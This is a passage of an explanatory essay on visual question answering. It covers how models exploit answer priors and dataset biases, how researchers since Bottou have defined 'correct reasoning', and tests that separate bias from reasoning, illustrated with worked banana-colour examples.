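# Correct Reasoning and Bias Exploitation in Visual Question Answering Models

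## What visual question answering is and how a model can guess

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a given image. For example, a system receives a photograph of a dinner table and the question "How many slices of pizza are there?", and must return the number shown. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu et al., 2015) proposed the open form of the task, in which people may ask whatever they like. Its example questions range from naming the cheese on a pizza to judging whether a person in the picture has perfect eyesight. About 89% of its answers are a single word, which made the task attractive as a test because a program can mark them. The task also had an obvious use in helping blind people. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li et al., 2018) assembled over 31,000 questions that blind people had asked aloud about photographs taken with their own phones.

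A model can answer many such questions correctly without working anything out from the image. In the standard example, most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model that answers "yellow" to every question about a banana's colour will usually be right. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) points out that linking the words "what", "color" and "bananas" to their most frequent answer is much easier to learn than detecting the banana and assessing its colour. *VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) uses the same fruit to contrast bias exploitation, meaning answers drawn from regularities of the training data, with correct reasoning, which it defines as "algebraically manipulating words and visual objects to answer a new question".

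The answer prior is how often each answer occurs in training for a given kind of question. For questions about the colour of bananas, it leans heavily towards "yellow". A shortcut is a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, as "bananas are yellow" fails on a green banana. A blind model receives the question but not the image, so its accuracy shows how well a system can do from the wording and the priors alone. Cadene and colleagues report that such a model answers roughly 44% of questions correctly on the second version of the VQA dataset.

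### The datasets and their answer priors

The strength of the priors depends a good deal on who wrote the questions and how. For the original VQA dataset, Agrawal and colleagues took 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and had crowd workers write three questions about each. They told the workers about a smart robot that could already recognise objects and scenes, and asked for questions that would stump it but that anyone looking at the picture could answer. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of workers who gave the same answer, so it gets full marks if it matches at least three of the ten and a third if it matches only one.

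The questions were easier to guess than the instructions were meant to allow. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". This was partly because workers could see the picture as they wrote. People seldom ask whether a picture contains a clock tower unless it does, and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

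Goyal and colleagues built the second version, VQA v2, to weaken these priors. For each question, they showed a worker 24 images similar to the original and asked for one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A blind model gives the same answer to both images in such a pair, so it must get at least one wrong. VQA v2 has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, and the entropy of the answers (a measure of how evenly they are spread) rose by 56% on average within question types. But workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, partly because some of the images they needed were rare. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a worker who needs a banana that is not yellow. Such images are rarest where the prior is strongest, so the method was probably least effective there.

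*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) uses 100,000 computer-rendered images of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Software generated about a million questions, each with a small program that computes the correct answer, so no human annotator is needed. For "How many red things are there?" the program selects the red objects in the scene's description and counts them. Johnson and colleagues discarded questions until the answers within each family of questions were about equally common, so a guess at a colour is right about one time in eight. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Because cubes have no usual colour, CLEVR cannot show what a model does when a familiar object looks wrong.

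*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) returned to photographs but kept the generated questions. It used 113,018 images with scene graphs, which are human annotations listing the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them. Software generated 22 million questions from these graphs, such as one about the colour of the fruit on the right side. Each question belongs to a group of questions of the same type about the same thing, such as the colour of apples or the material of tables. Within each group, Hudson and Manning removed some of the questions with the most common answers. This left a balanced set of 1.7 million questions and raised the entropy of the answers by 72%. They deliberately preserved the ranking of answers, so the most common apple colour before balancing is still the most common afterwards. Each group therefore still has a head of frequent answers and a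 tail of rare ones, which later researchers have made use of.

### The detector-based transformer

From about 2019 to 2021, the typical VQA model was a transformer (a neural network built from the attention operation described below) that got its visual input from a separate object detector. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) set the pattern, and Jaunet and colleagues studied a smaller variant of it. These models are now outdated, but much of the evidence on reasoning and guessing comes from them, as does the working definition, which refers to "words and visual objects".

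The first step is to turn the image and the question into vectors, which are lists of numbers. In LXMERT, the pre-trained detector, which Tan and Bansal left unchanged, picks out 36 objects per image. For each object it supplies 2,048 numbers describing its appearance and four giving the corners of its box. The model projects both sets of numbers to a common length and averages them into one vector per object. It splits the question into words or pieces of words, each with a vector that combines its identity and its position in the sentence, and adds a marker at the front whose vector is later used to predict the answer. The rest of the model never receives the pixels, so if the detector misses the banana, or describes its shape well but its colour badly, the answer prior may be the best information left.

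Next, attention mixes the vectors. To update one item, with vector x, the model computes a score a_j for how well x matches each item y_j in some set, converts the scores into weights

α_j = exp(a_j) / Σ_k exp(a_k),

and forms the weighted sum Σ_j α_j y_j, which it adds to what x already held. (In practice learned transformations act on the vectors first.) Suppose the item is the word "banana", and that its scores against three detected objects are 2 for the banana, 0 for the bowl and 0 for the table. The banana then gets a weight of 0.79 and the other two share the remaining 0.21, so the word's new vector takes in mostly the appearance of the actual fruit. An attention head is one unit that performs this operation with its own learned way of scoring, and each layer runs several heads side by side; Jaunet and colleagues used four. In LXMERT nine layers relate words to words and five relate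 objects to objects. Five more then let words draw on objects and objects on words.

In the last step, a small network takes the final vector of the marker and scores each answer that was frequent in training, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. Tan and Bansal's list for pretraining held 9,500 answers and covered about 90% of the questions in their three question datasets. Such a model can never give a correct answer that was too rare to make the list.

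Training does not take into account how the model arrives at an answer. The standard objective, which Cadene and colleagues write out, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a model is asked the color of the bananas in 100 pictures, 90 yellow and 10 green. If it starts with equal probability on all 9,500 answers, its loss is about 9.16 (in natural logarithms). If it learns to say "yellow" with probability 0.9 and "green" with 0.1, whatever the picture, the loss falls to 0.33. Using the image can lower the loss by at most that remaining 0.33. Few question groups are this lopsided, but the example shows why a model may learn the prior early and then have little pressure to learn to use the image.

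### Vision-language models today

VQA is now mostly one ability among many of large pretrained models. *From Image to Language* (Ishmam, Shovon and colleagues, 2023) traces the move away from systems that extracted features, fused them and passed them to a classifier or generator. The newer models usually have three parts: a vision encoder, a small projector and a language model (*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, 2026). The encoder cuts the image into a grid of patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels each (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026), turns each patch into a vector, and lets the patches exchange information by attention. The projector maps the results into the space the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the image and question as one sequence and writes its answer as free text.

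The design varies between models. In Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025), the projector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one. One version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder and projects patches of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the language model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Both families can write out reasoning before they answer. None of these designs needs a detector to decide in advance what counts as an object, or a fixed list of permitted answers.

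The scale of training has changed even more. LXMERT's pretraining used 180,000 images and about 100 million words of text. Qwen reports training Qwen3-VL on over two trillion tokens (words, pieces of words and pieces of images), starting from a language model that had already learned from text. The data include captioned images and documents from the web as well as VQA examples. This makes the answer prior harder to measure. With GQA, anyone can count how often each colour occurs for apples. A current model may have learned that bananas are yellow from pictures, captions or recipes, and there is no question group in which to look up the frequency.

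Researchers can still test whether a model is guessing from prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what colour the object is in the picture or what colour it usually is. "Red" is wrong for the first question but right for the second, so knowing the usual colour is not itself a defect. Researchers also still test models without images. They once trained a separate question-only model for this, but *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* runs the same model on the same text with the images left out, which takes less compute.

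### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Go back to the hundred bananas, of which 90 are yellow. A model that always says "yellow" scores 90%. A model that reads the colour off each image, and misreads ten, also scores 90%. In general, if y is a model's accuracy on the yellow bananas and r its accuracy on the rest, its overall accuracy is

0.9y + 0.1r,

and many pairs of values give 0.9. The constant answer has y = 1 and r = 0. A model that misreads one banana in ten regardless of colour has y = r = 0.9. A third might get every unusual banana right and slip on ten of the yellow ones. Testing on a million more bananas in the same proportions would make the 90% more precise without separating these cases. Nor does a better score settle the matter, since a model could reach 95% and still call half of the unusual bananas yellow.

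Current models have the same problem with counting. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary pictures with edited ones in which a familiar thing has the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. On an ordinary picture the usual number is also the correct one, so accuracy there doesn't show whether a model counted or recalled that number. With written reasoning switched off, sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored 97.5% on the edited ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but it scored 47.5% on the edited ones, well below the 64.6% of the largest Gemma 4 model tested.

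When a blind person asks about an unusual object, a model that guesses may fluently describe the usual one instead. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that blind and low-vision users cannot independently confirm what an AI system tells them about an image. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 such users of an app built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Counting errors from any cause, 22.2% of the app's answers were wrong, and some errors were as hard to notice as a mix-up between 100 mg and 200 mg of a medicine. Users still rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average.

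## How "correct reasoning" has been defined

The definition of correct reasoning that Jaunet and colleagues used comes from an essay about machine learning in general. In *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning*, Bottou (2011) suggested that a plausible definition of reasoning is "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". The 2014 journal version kept this wording. VQA researchers later altered it and introduced the word "correct".

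### Bottou's definition

By previously acquired knowledge, Bottou mostly means modules that have already been trained. One example is a system that names the person in a photograph. Photographs labelled with names are hard to collect, but pairs of faces are easy to collect. Two faces in the same picture probably belong to different people, and two faces in successive video frames probably belong to the same person. An engineer can use these pairs to train a preprocessor, which turns a face into a compact description, together with a comparator, which determines whether two descriptions match. The engineer then joins the preprocessor to a new module that outputs names, and trains the result on the few labelled photographs. The combined system answers a question ("who is this?") that the preprocessor was not originally trained to answer.

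Bottou regards this as a rudimentary form of reasoning and admits that the parallel is bold, since ordinary reasoning works on premises and conclusions, but argues that algebraic structures have mattered more in the history of mathematics than the objects they operate on. Bottou also has a practical reason for choosing a modest definition. Programs that search through logical formulas soon face too many combinations, whereas people understand a scene just by looking at it. To Bottou, this suggests a layer of informal reasoning beneath logic, which researchers might reach by gradually enriching how trained modules combine.

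A reasoning system, in the essay's more formal statement, is a space of models plus composition rules that map it onto a space of questions. The mapping has to preserve structure (mathematicians call such a mapping a homomorphism). If M(q) is the model that answers question q, and ∘ stands for combining two questions or two models, then

M(q₁ ∘ q₂) = M(q₁) ∘ M(q₂).

In other words, a system that has a model for each part of a question can build a model for the whole.

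### Composing an answer from operations

A small scene shows what "algebraic" means here. Let S contain four objects: a green banana on the left (b), a red apple in the middle (a₁), a green apple on the right (a₂) and a blue bowl behind them (c). Three kinds of operation are available. *Find* takes a set of objects and returns those of a given kind, *filter* takes a set and returns those with a given property, and *compare* takes two objects and reports whether their colours match. To answer "Is the banana the same colour as the apple on the right?", a system computes:

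1. find banana in S → {b}
2. find apple in S → {a₁, a₂}
3. filter {a₁, a₂} by "on the right" → {a₂}
4. compare b with a₂ → yes

Find and filter both take a set and return a set, so the output of one can serve as the input of another. Bottou notes that operations of this sort can chain to any depth. With ten kinds of object and eight colours, just 18 find and filter operations yield 80 descriptions, such as "green apple", and 6,400 ordered pairs of descriptions to compare. A system that has learned the 18 operations properly can pick out a blue apple even if its training contained none, but a learned association between "apple" and "red" will not help it do so.

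*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) describes a model built on this plan. The model constructs an explicit program from the question, and a learned engine executes it. A transformer such as LXMERT has no separate find or filter operation. Any equivalent steps would happen through attention and the other learned transformations in its layers, where nobody can read them directly.

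### The version for visual question answering

In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) replaced "previously acquired knowledge" with "words and visual objects" and interpreted reasoning as the opposite of exploiting spurious biases in the training data. They conceded that reasoning is hard to define exactly, as did Jaunet and colleagues (largely the same team) in almost the same words.

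Replacing previously acquired knowledge with words and visual objects changes what the definition covers, because a model acquires that knowledge in training but receives the words and objects with the question. In Bottou's sense, a model can reason from the knowledge that most bananas are yellow. The VQA version doesn't list such knowledge, and the sentence about biases seems to exclude it. Read literally, the new wording excludes too much, since a model can't find a banana without having learned what bananas look like. Kervadec and colleagues presumably meant to allow knowledge of how to recognise and combine things, and to rule out knowledge of which answers are common.

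Other researchers define reasoning partly by its use of prior knowledge. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (2020) separates perception questions from reasoning questions. A person can answer a perception question by recognising objects, their properties and their positions, with at most one step of reasoning. A reasoning question requires perception combined with prior knowledge, further reasoning or both. One example asks what time of day someone would serve the meal in the picture. To answer it, a model must recognise the food and also know what people eat for breakfast. Under this scheme, the colour of a banana is a perception question, so the standard example of failed reasoning in VQA would hardly involve reasoning. *Visual Knowledge in the Big Model Era* (2024), a survey, describes visual reasoning as methodical operations that draw on both what a system observes and what it already knows.

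### Procedure, negation and test score

Researchers in this literature define correct reasoning in three ways, and they often switch between them without saying so. The first definition is procedural and requires the model to combine words and objects by operations such as find and filter. The second requires only that the model not exploit biases. The third equates reasoning with accuracy on questions chosen so that guessing from the prior fails.

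All three appear in the paper by Kervadec and colleagues. It defines reasoning by procedure, interprets it by negation in the next sentence, and for its experiments measures it as the capacity to answer questions whose correct answer is rare within their question group. Kervadec's thesis, *Biais et raisonnement dans les systèmes de questions réponses visuelles*, takes a similar approach. According to Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, the thesis recognises reasoning by "what it is not" and concludes that accuracy on out-of-distribution tests can quantify it. However, the thesis's abstract warns that benchmarks give an incomplete understanding of what models can do, and the thesis also studies the models' attention.

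Under all of the definitions, a model that calls a yellow banana yellow without using the image is not reasoning, and it gets no credit for this on a test of rare answers. The definitions differ on less clear cases.

| What the model does | By procedure | By negation | By test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a green banana, misreads its colour, answers "yellow" | Reasoning | Reasoning | Lowers the score |
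| Picks a colour at random and hits on "green" for a green banana | Not reasoning | Reasoning | Raises the score |
| Answers "yellow" for a yellow banana without using the image | Not reasoning | Not reasoning | No effect |

If correct reasoning is defined as the opposite of exploiting bias, a random guess counts as correct reasoning, because it exploits no bias. The definition works only if models have just two ways of answering, and they have more. Jaunet and colleagues are more careful when they discuss scores. They write that if a model gets a rare answer right, "there are chances" that it has not used statistical biases.

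More recent papers have not settled on one definition either. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) combines procedure with negation. It calls a visual question process-like if some process P, applied to the image I, the question Q and the decision d that the model has to make, yields the correct answer,

A* = P(I, Q, d),

and if neither language statistics nor general expectations about the scene can reliably supply that answer. Almost any correct answer is the output of some process, so most of the work falls to the second condition, which is again a negation. The definition also applies to questions, so a model may still answer a process-like question by luck.

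*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) uses "reasoning" in nearly the opposite sense to the VQA researchers of 2021. It splits visual reasoning into three abilities and applies the label "reasoning" to one of them, language-side inference, which it measures without visual input. Under this definition, a correct answer given without the image is evidence of reasoning, whereas for Kervadec and colleagues it would suggest a shortcut.

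### When good reasoning gives the biased answer

Bottou's list of reasoning systems includes first-order logic, probabilistic inference, causal reasoning, Newtonian mechanics, and spatial and social reasoning. It also includes mythology and astrology, which apply rules to deities and planets. Bottou thinks such unfalsifiable systems are unlikely to predict anything useful, but still counts them as reasoning systems. On this broad view, a model that draws on an answer prior may well be reasoning, particularly if it combines the prior with other information.

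Suppose that 90% of the bananas in training were yellow and 10% green, and that a model now receives a photograph taken in poor light. The banana looks greenish. A yellow banana would look like this with probability 0.2, and a green one with probability 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the banana is yellow:

P(yellow | greenish) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

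The visual evidence favours green by 3.5 to 1, but the prior favours yellow by 9 to 1, so an ideal reasoner answers "yellow". If the banana is green, that answer is wrong, even though the reasoner used the image properly.

The example is a stronger objection to the definition by test score when extended to a whole dataset. Suppose every banana looks either greenish, with the probabilities above, or yellowish, with probability 0.8 if it is yellow and 0.3 if it is green. If a banana looks yellowish, the probability that it is yellow is 0.96, so the ideal reasoner answers "yellow" however the banana looks. Out of 100 bananas, it gets all 90 yellow ones right and all 10 green ones wrong, and its answers are identical to those of a model that never uses the image. The two differ only in confidence, since the reasoner's probability for yellow is 0.72 or 0.96 depending on the image, while the other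 model's is always 0.9. A model that ignores the prior and reports how the banana looks gets 79 right, made up of 72 yellow bananas and 7 green ones. Its accuracy on rare answers is 70%, compared with zero for the ideal reasoner, even though it ignores relevant information and makes more than twice as many mistakes.

This objection depends on the evidence being weak. In good light, a yellow banana might look greenish with probability 0.01 and a green one with probability 0.9. A greenish look then favours green by 90 to 1, which raises the probability of green to about 0.91, so the ideal reasoner says "green". Bayes' rule therefore does not justify calling an obviously green banana yellow. A model that does so either has poor vision or gives the prior too much weight. People counted correctly in nearly all of the edited pictures that Alzahrani and colleagues used, so the evidence in those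 pictures was generally strong enough to override expectation.

For a detector-based model, however, the relevant evidence is the detector's output, which can be weak even when the photograph is clear. Kervadec and colleagues themselves note that if the detector misses or misclassifies an object that the question depends on, even a perfect VQA model cannot predict the correct answer without statistical shortcuts. Relying on the prior in that case does not seem to be the opposite of reasoning.

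### What counts as a new question

Both versions of the definition require a new question, but neither specifies how new it must be. In Bottou's examples, the system takes on a task that none of its parts was trained for. By that standard, few questions in a VQA test are new. A model trained on the balanced GQA set, for example, has been trained on more than 900,000 questions generated by the same software as the test questions, many of them about colour. By the loosest standard, any question about an unfamiliar photograph is new, so even a model that always answers "yellow" is answering new questions.

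Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, use an intermediate standard. They treat a question as out-of-distribution if its correct answer is rare for that kind of question, as with a picture of a blue rose. The training data may include roses, blue things and perhaps even a few blue roses, so they test how models handle rare answers. They contrast reasoning with "educated guesses", which are less likely to succeed when the answer is rare. But a model that has memorised a few blue roses can also answer correctly.

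The algebraic part of the definition suggests a stricter test, in which every part of a question is familiar but the combination is new. If training covered 60 of the 80 combinations of colour and kind in the earlier example, the other 20 would be new, and a model could answer questions about them correctly by combining what it had learned. The 2020 paper mentions a benchmark of roughly this type, CLOSURE, which combines known linguistic structures in ways absent from the models' training data. The leading models of the time failed on it.

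How often a model has seen a type of problem also matters. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one style with a model that has seen 10,000. Solving the fourth may take real effort, while solving the 10,001st can become something like muscle memory, even though its exact wording is new. Novelty is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the training data, and for current models it is as hard to measure as the answer prior.

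### Errors and lucky answers

"Correct" could describe the steps or the answer. A model may reason sensibly from wrong evidence, as when its detector labels a green banana yellow. *Seeing is not Enough* calls this a perceptual failure, meaning that the evidence the model extracted, e(I), lacks the information the question depends on. A process failure occurs when the model extracted that information but its answer doesn't follow from it. The paper's consistency measure checks whether the answer equals P(e(I), Q, d), the result of applying the right process to whatever the model extracted. The banana example passes this check even though the answer is wrong.

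The converse problem is that a model can reach the right answer by luck. In the fruit scene above, a model might mistakenly pick out the green apple when the question is about the banana, read its colour accurately and answer "green". The answer is right even though the derivation is wrong. This must happen often with yes/no questions, because a faulty derivation still ends in the right answer half of the time if the effects of an error are random.

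Reich and Schultz formalize the link between reasoning and score as "Answer → Reasoning", meaning that a correct answer implies correct reasoning. Their truth table therefore allows a wrong answer from correct reasoning, but not a correct answer from incorrect reasoning. They intend this to describe an ideal test, in which shortcuts never succeed, and expect real tests to fall somewhat short. The green apple example shows one way this happens. Reich and Schultz also argue that the statement is incomplete, and add visual grounding (reliance on the relevant part of the image) as a separate condition.

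Nwadike and colleagues account for lucky answers by assessing the reasoning steps directly. They call a written line of reasoning valid if each step is correct by the rules of the problem and the steps fit together, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. A right answer with an invalid derivation then does not count as correct reasoning. This seems the better use of "correct", but it requires access to the steps, and a detector-based VQA model outputs only an answer.

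### A process or a pattern of behaviour

Reich and Schultz compare a person who looks up products in a fixed table with one who has learned how multiplication works. Both give the same answers for numbers in the table, so test scores can distinguish them only if the test includes other numbers. Judged by procedure, only the second person is multiplying, even when their scores are the same.

Philosophers have argued about an extreme version of this case since 1981, when Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold any conversation because a large team had stored good replies in advance. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports a consensus that such a machine would not be intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on the internal processing behind the behaviour. For VQA, this view favours defining correct reasoning by the procedure a model uses to reach its answer.

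One reply is that nobody could build a machine that answers from a stored table. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) accepts that the table would be finite, but points out that it grows exponentially with the length of the conversation and would not fit inside the observed universe. The number of possible inputs grows similarly in visual question answering. CLEVR's shapes, sizes, materials and colours combine into 96 varieties of object, so a row of ten can take 96¹⁰ forms, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, while the dataset has 100,000 images. A model that answers well across random scenes can't have stored them all. *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* argues more generally that some behaviour is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities.

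This helps against complete memorisation but much less against shortcuts, because a shortcut needs only a very small lookup table. A single entry that gives "yellow" as the colour of any banana is right nine times out of ten. To detect the shortcut, a researcher has to ask about cases where that answer is wrong.

*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) generalises the problem as equifinality, where different processes lead to the same outcome. It recommends changing the conditions and observing where behaviour diverges. In one of its examples, very simple controllers that move a simulated robot's legs in a fixed rhythm, without sensors, compete with learned controllers on standard locomotion tests. When researchers add noise to the sensors, the learned controllers get much worse and the simple ones keep working. The system that ignores its input is the more robust one here, so robustness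 alone cannot show that a VQA model uses the evidence it is given.

The same difficulty affects a measure that Højer (2025) proposes for language models in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. Højer calls a model approximately invariant if changing the input without changing its logic, such as by rewording it, shifts the model's output distribution by at most a small amount ε. A VQA model that answers "yellow" to every question about a banana satisfies this with ε = 0. Another of Højer's measures requires the model to assign a probability of at least 1 − δ to a conclusion that follows by a logical rule. The counterpart in VQA would be to require that the model's answer change when the banana's color changes.

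*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) treats the choice between table look-up and something richer as a question about the algorithm a model runs. An internal state represents a feature, such as the banana's colour, if the state carries information about the colour, the model can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the colour, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. These conditions don't require the behaviour to succeed, just as a traveller who consistently holds a map the wrong way round gets lost but is still using the map. Researchers can therefore test for a representation even where the model's answers are wrong, by altering the state and checking whether the answer changes to match.

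Researchers who agree that reasoning is a process still differ on which process it is. Nwadike and colleagues define it as search, in which each intermediate result helps to determine both the next step and when to stop. The chain of find, filter and compare in the fruit scene would not meet this definition, because the question fixes all four steps in advance. A model that makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers cannot carry out searches of unlimited length. Højer considers the usual definitions of reasoning, as logical and systematic thinking, so ill-suited to language models that "inference" would be a better word. Bottou had avoided this dispute by counting very simple manipulations as reasoning, but that definition excludes little.

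### Working with a rough definition

Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth about reasoning and no formal proof that their better model reasons more, but they consider their evidence sufficient. This position is defensible because researchers can study a distinction without being able to classify every case, provided that some cases are clear. A model that answers "yellow" whatever the picture contains is not reasoning about the picture under any of the VQA definitions, and one that reliably answers questions about combinations absent from its training data is doing something better. Yetman similarly offers sufficient conditions for representation while doubting that a full analysis of the concept is possible.

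A rough definition can also suggest experiments, even if it doesn't settle borderline cases. If reasoning consists of manipulating words and objects, it should be easier to learn when the objects are identified accurately. Kervadec and colleagues tested this with an oracle model, which receives human annotations instead of a detector's output. In *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA*, the same group used the procedural definition as a training signal, adding a loss term that trains a model to predict the sequence of operations a question requires.

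The defence requires researchers to keep the definition of reasoning separate from its measurement. If they define reasoning as accuracy on rare answers, a model that improves on rare answers reasons better by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. They can instead define reasoning as the composition of operations on words and objects, and treat accuracy on rare answers as evidence of it. Lucky guesses and vision errors can make that evidence misleading, but researchers can check it against other evidence, such as what happens to the answer when the image changes.

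## When a learned regularity counts as a bias

Everything a model learns is a regularity in its training data, including what a banana looks like, so if reasoning is the opposite of exploiting bias, researchers need a way to tell which regularities are biases. In *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2018) searched one model's behaviour on over 200,000 questions for recurring combinations of the words in the question, the kind of image region the model attended to and its answer. The model usually answered "green" when asked the colour of grass, and tended to answer "fall" when asked about the time of year while attending to leafless trees. The researchers call both patterns statistical biases, although a person would also take bare trees as a sign of autumn.

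Two regularities are useful for testing a definition of bias. The first, "roses are red", is roughly true of the world, and Kervadec and colleagues note that such tendencies remained after GQA was balanced. The second, that questions beginning "Do you see a" mostly have the answer "yes", arose because Agrawal and colleagues' question writers could see the image. *Visual Dialog* (2016) hid the image from the people asking questions, and "yes" made up 46.96% of the yes/no answers in its dataset, compared with 61.40% in the original VQA dataset. *Context-VQA* (2023) gave some of its question writers only a description of the image, partly for the same reason. Hiding the image from question writers doesn't change what colour roses are, so a good definition should probably be able to treat the two regularities differently.

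### No single feature should predict the answer

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, treat them alike. They were writing about language tasks, and define a competency problem as one in which no single feature of the input gives any information about the correct label. With two labels, this means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5

for every feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a particular word. Their example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic, and reads the rest of the sentence. On this view all correlations between single features and labels are spurious.

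Gardner and colleagues model these correlations as the result of selective discarding. A person draws an example from an unbiased source. If it has feature xᵢ and the label 0, the person discards it with probability rᵢ and draws again. Among the remaining examples with the feature, the share with label 1 is 1/(2 − rᵢ). This model fits questions that begin with "Do you see a" rather well. If half of these questions would naturally have the answer "yes", and the observed share is 87% (the score for always answering "yes"), then rᵢ is about 0.85, as if people discarded 85% of the questions whose answer was "no". Collecting more questions in the same way leaves the share at 87%.

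To detect such correlations, they compute

z* = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of examples with the feature, p̂ is the observed share with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without bias. (Their formula for the variance of p̂ contains an extra square, but the test doesn't use it.) If 87 of 100 "Do you see a" questions have the answer "yes", then z* = 0.37/0.05 = 7.4. When Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z* of about 5. Now take 100 questions about the colour of a rose, with ten possible colours, so that p₀ = 0.1. If 60 of the roses are red, z* is 0.5/0.03, or 16.7. The true fact about the world fails the test by a wider margin than the artefact.

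The test also becomes harder to pass as datasets grow. With 100 examples and two labels, a feature reaches a z* of 5 only if at least 75% of them have the same label, but with 10,000 examples 52.5% is enough. In SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Gardner and colleagues found significant correlations for ordinary words such as "for" and "near". Models learn these correlations. When shown only a single word, a model trained on SNLI gave the associated label a probability 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher, on average, for words with a high z* than for words with a low one.

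Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on the word "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews, and object to it only when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. In a dataset about which word a phrase attaches to, they also exempt "have" followed by "of" because the grammar almost determines the answer. That judgement depends on knowledge of English and cannot be derived from z*. VQA would need many more exceptions because its features include the contents of the image. For example, a model should use green in the region of the banana to predict the answer "green".

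### Changing the feature should not change the answer

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that a correlation between a feature and the correct answer is most troubling when changing the feature would not change the answer. In the paper's toy model of restaurant reviews, each sentence has a topic (pizza or sushi), a linking phrase ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective, and only the last two determine the sentiment. The reviewers prefer pizza, and α measures how strongly. Positive pizza reviews and negative sushi reviews each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are positive. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review does not change its sentiment, so the word is informative even though the label is invariant to it.

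A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. Suppose that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones use a negated phrase, such as "wasn't disappointing". "Delicious" then appears equally often in both groups and predicts nothing by itself, although replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, and that identifying spurious features requires domain knowledge.

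*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) turns the idea into a requirement on the model f:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)),

where X(z) and X(z′) are versions of one input that differ only in an irrelevant property z. "Do you see a" is an easy case. Rewording "Do you see a clock tower?" as "Is there a clock tower?" leaves the right answer unchanged, so the model's answer should stay the same too.

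The rose example is harder, because the result depends on what one changes and what one holds fixed. If an editor replaced a blue rose in a clear photograph with a tulip of the same blue, the right answer would still be "blue". The kind of flower is therefore spurious here, even though most roses are red. A black-and-white photograph has no visible colour to hold fixed, so "red" is a sensible guess for a rose and "yellow" for a daffodil. A model that gave both the same answer would be ignoring the best evidence it had. The wording of the question can also matter. If the picture shows a red rose beside a white lily, changing "rose" to "lily" in the question changes the correct answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that many supposedly spurious features are like the word "rose" in this question, in that the answer depends on them but they do not determine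 it alone. A model should be sensitive to such features, so neither Gardner's condition nor invariance suits them.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of test that follow from the invariance view. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the wording of the question. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should alter the answer, such as recolouring the rose. A VQA model needs to pass both, since a model that always gives the same answer would pass any invariance test.

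### What balancing would remove

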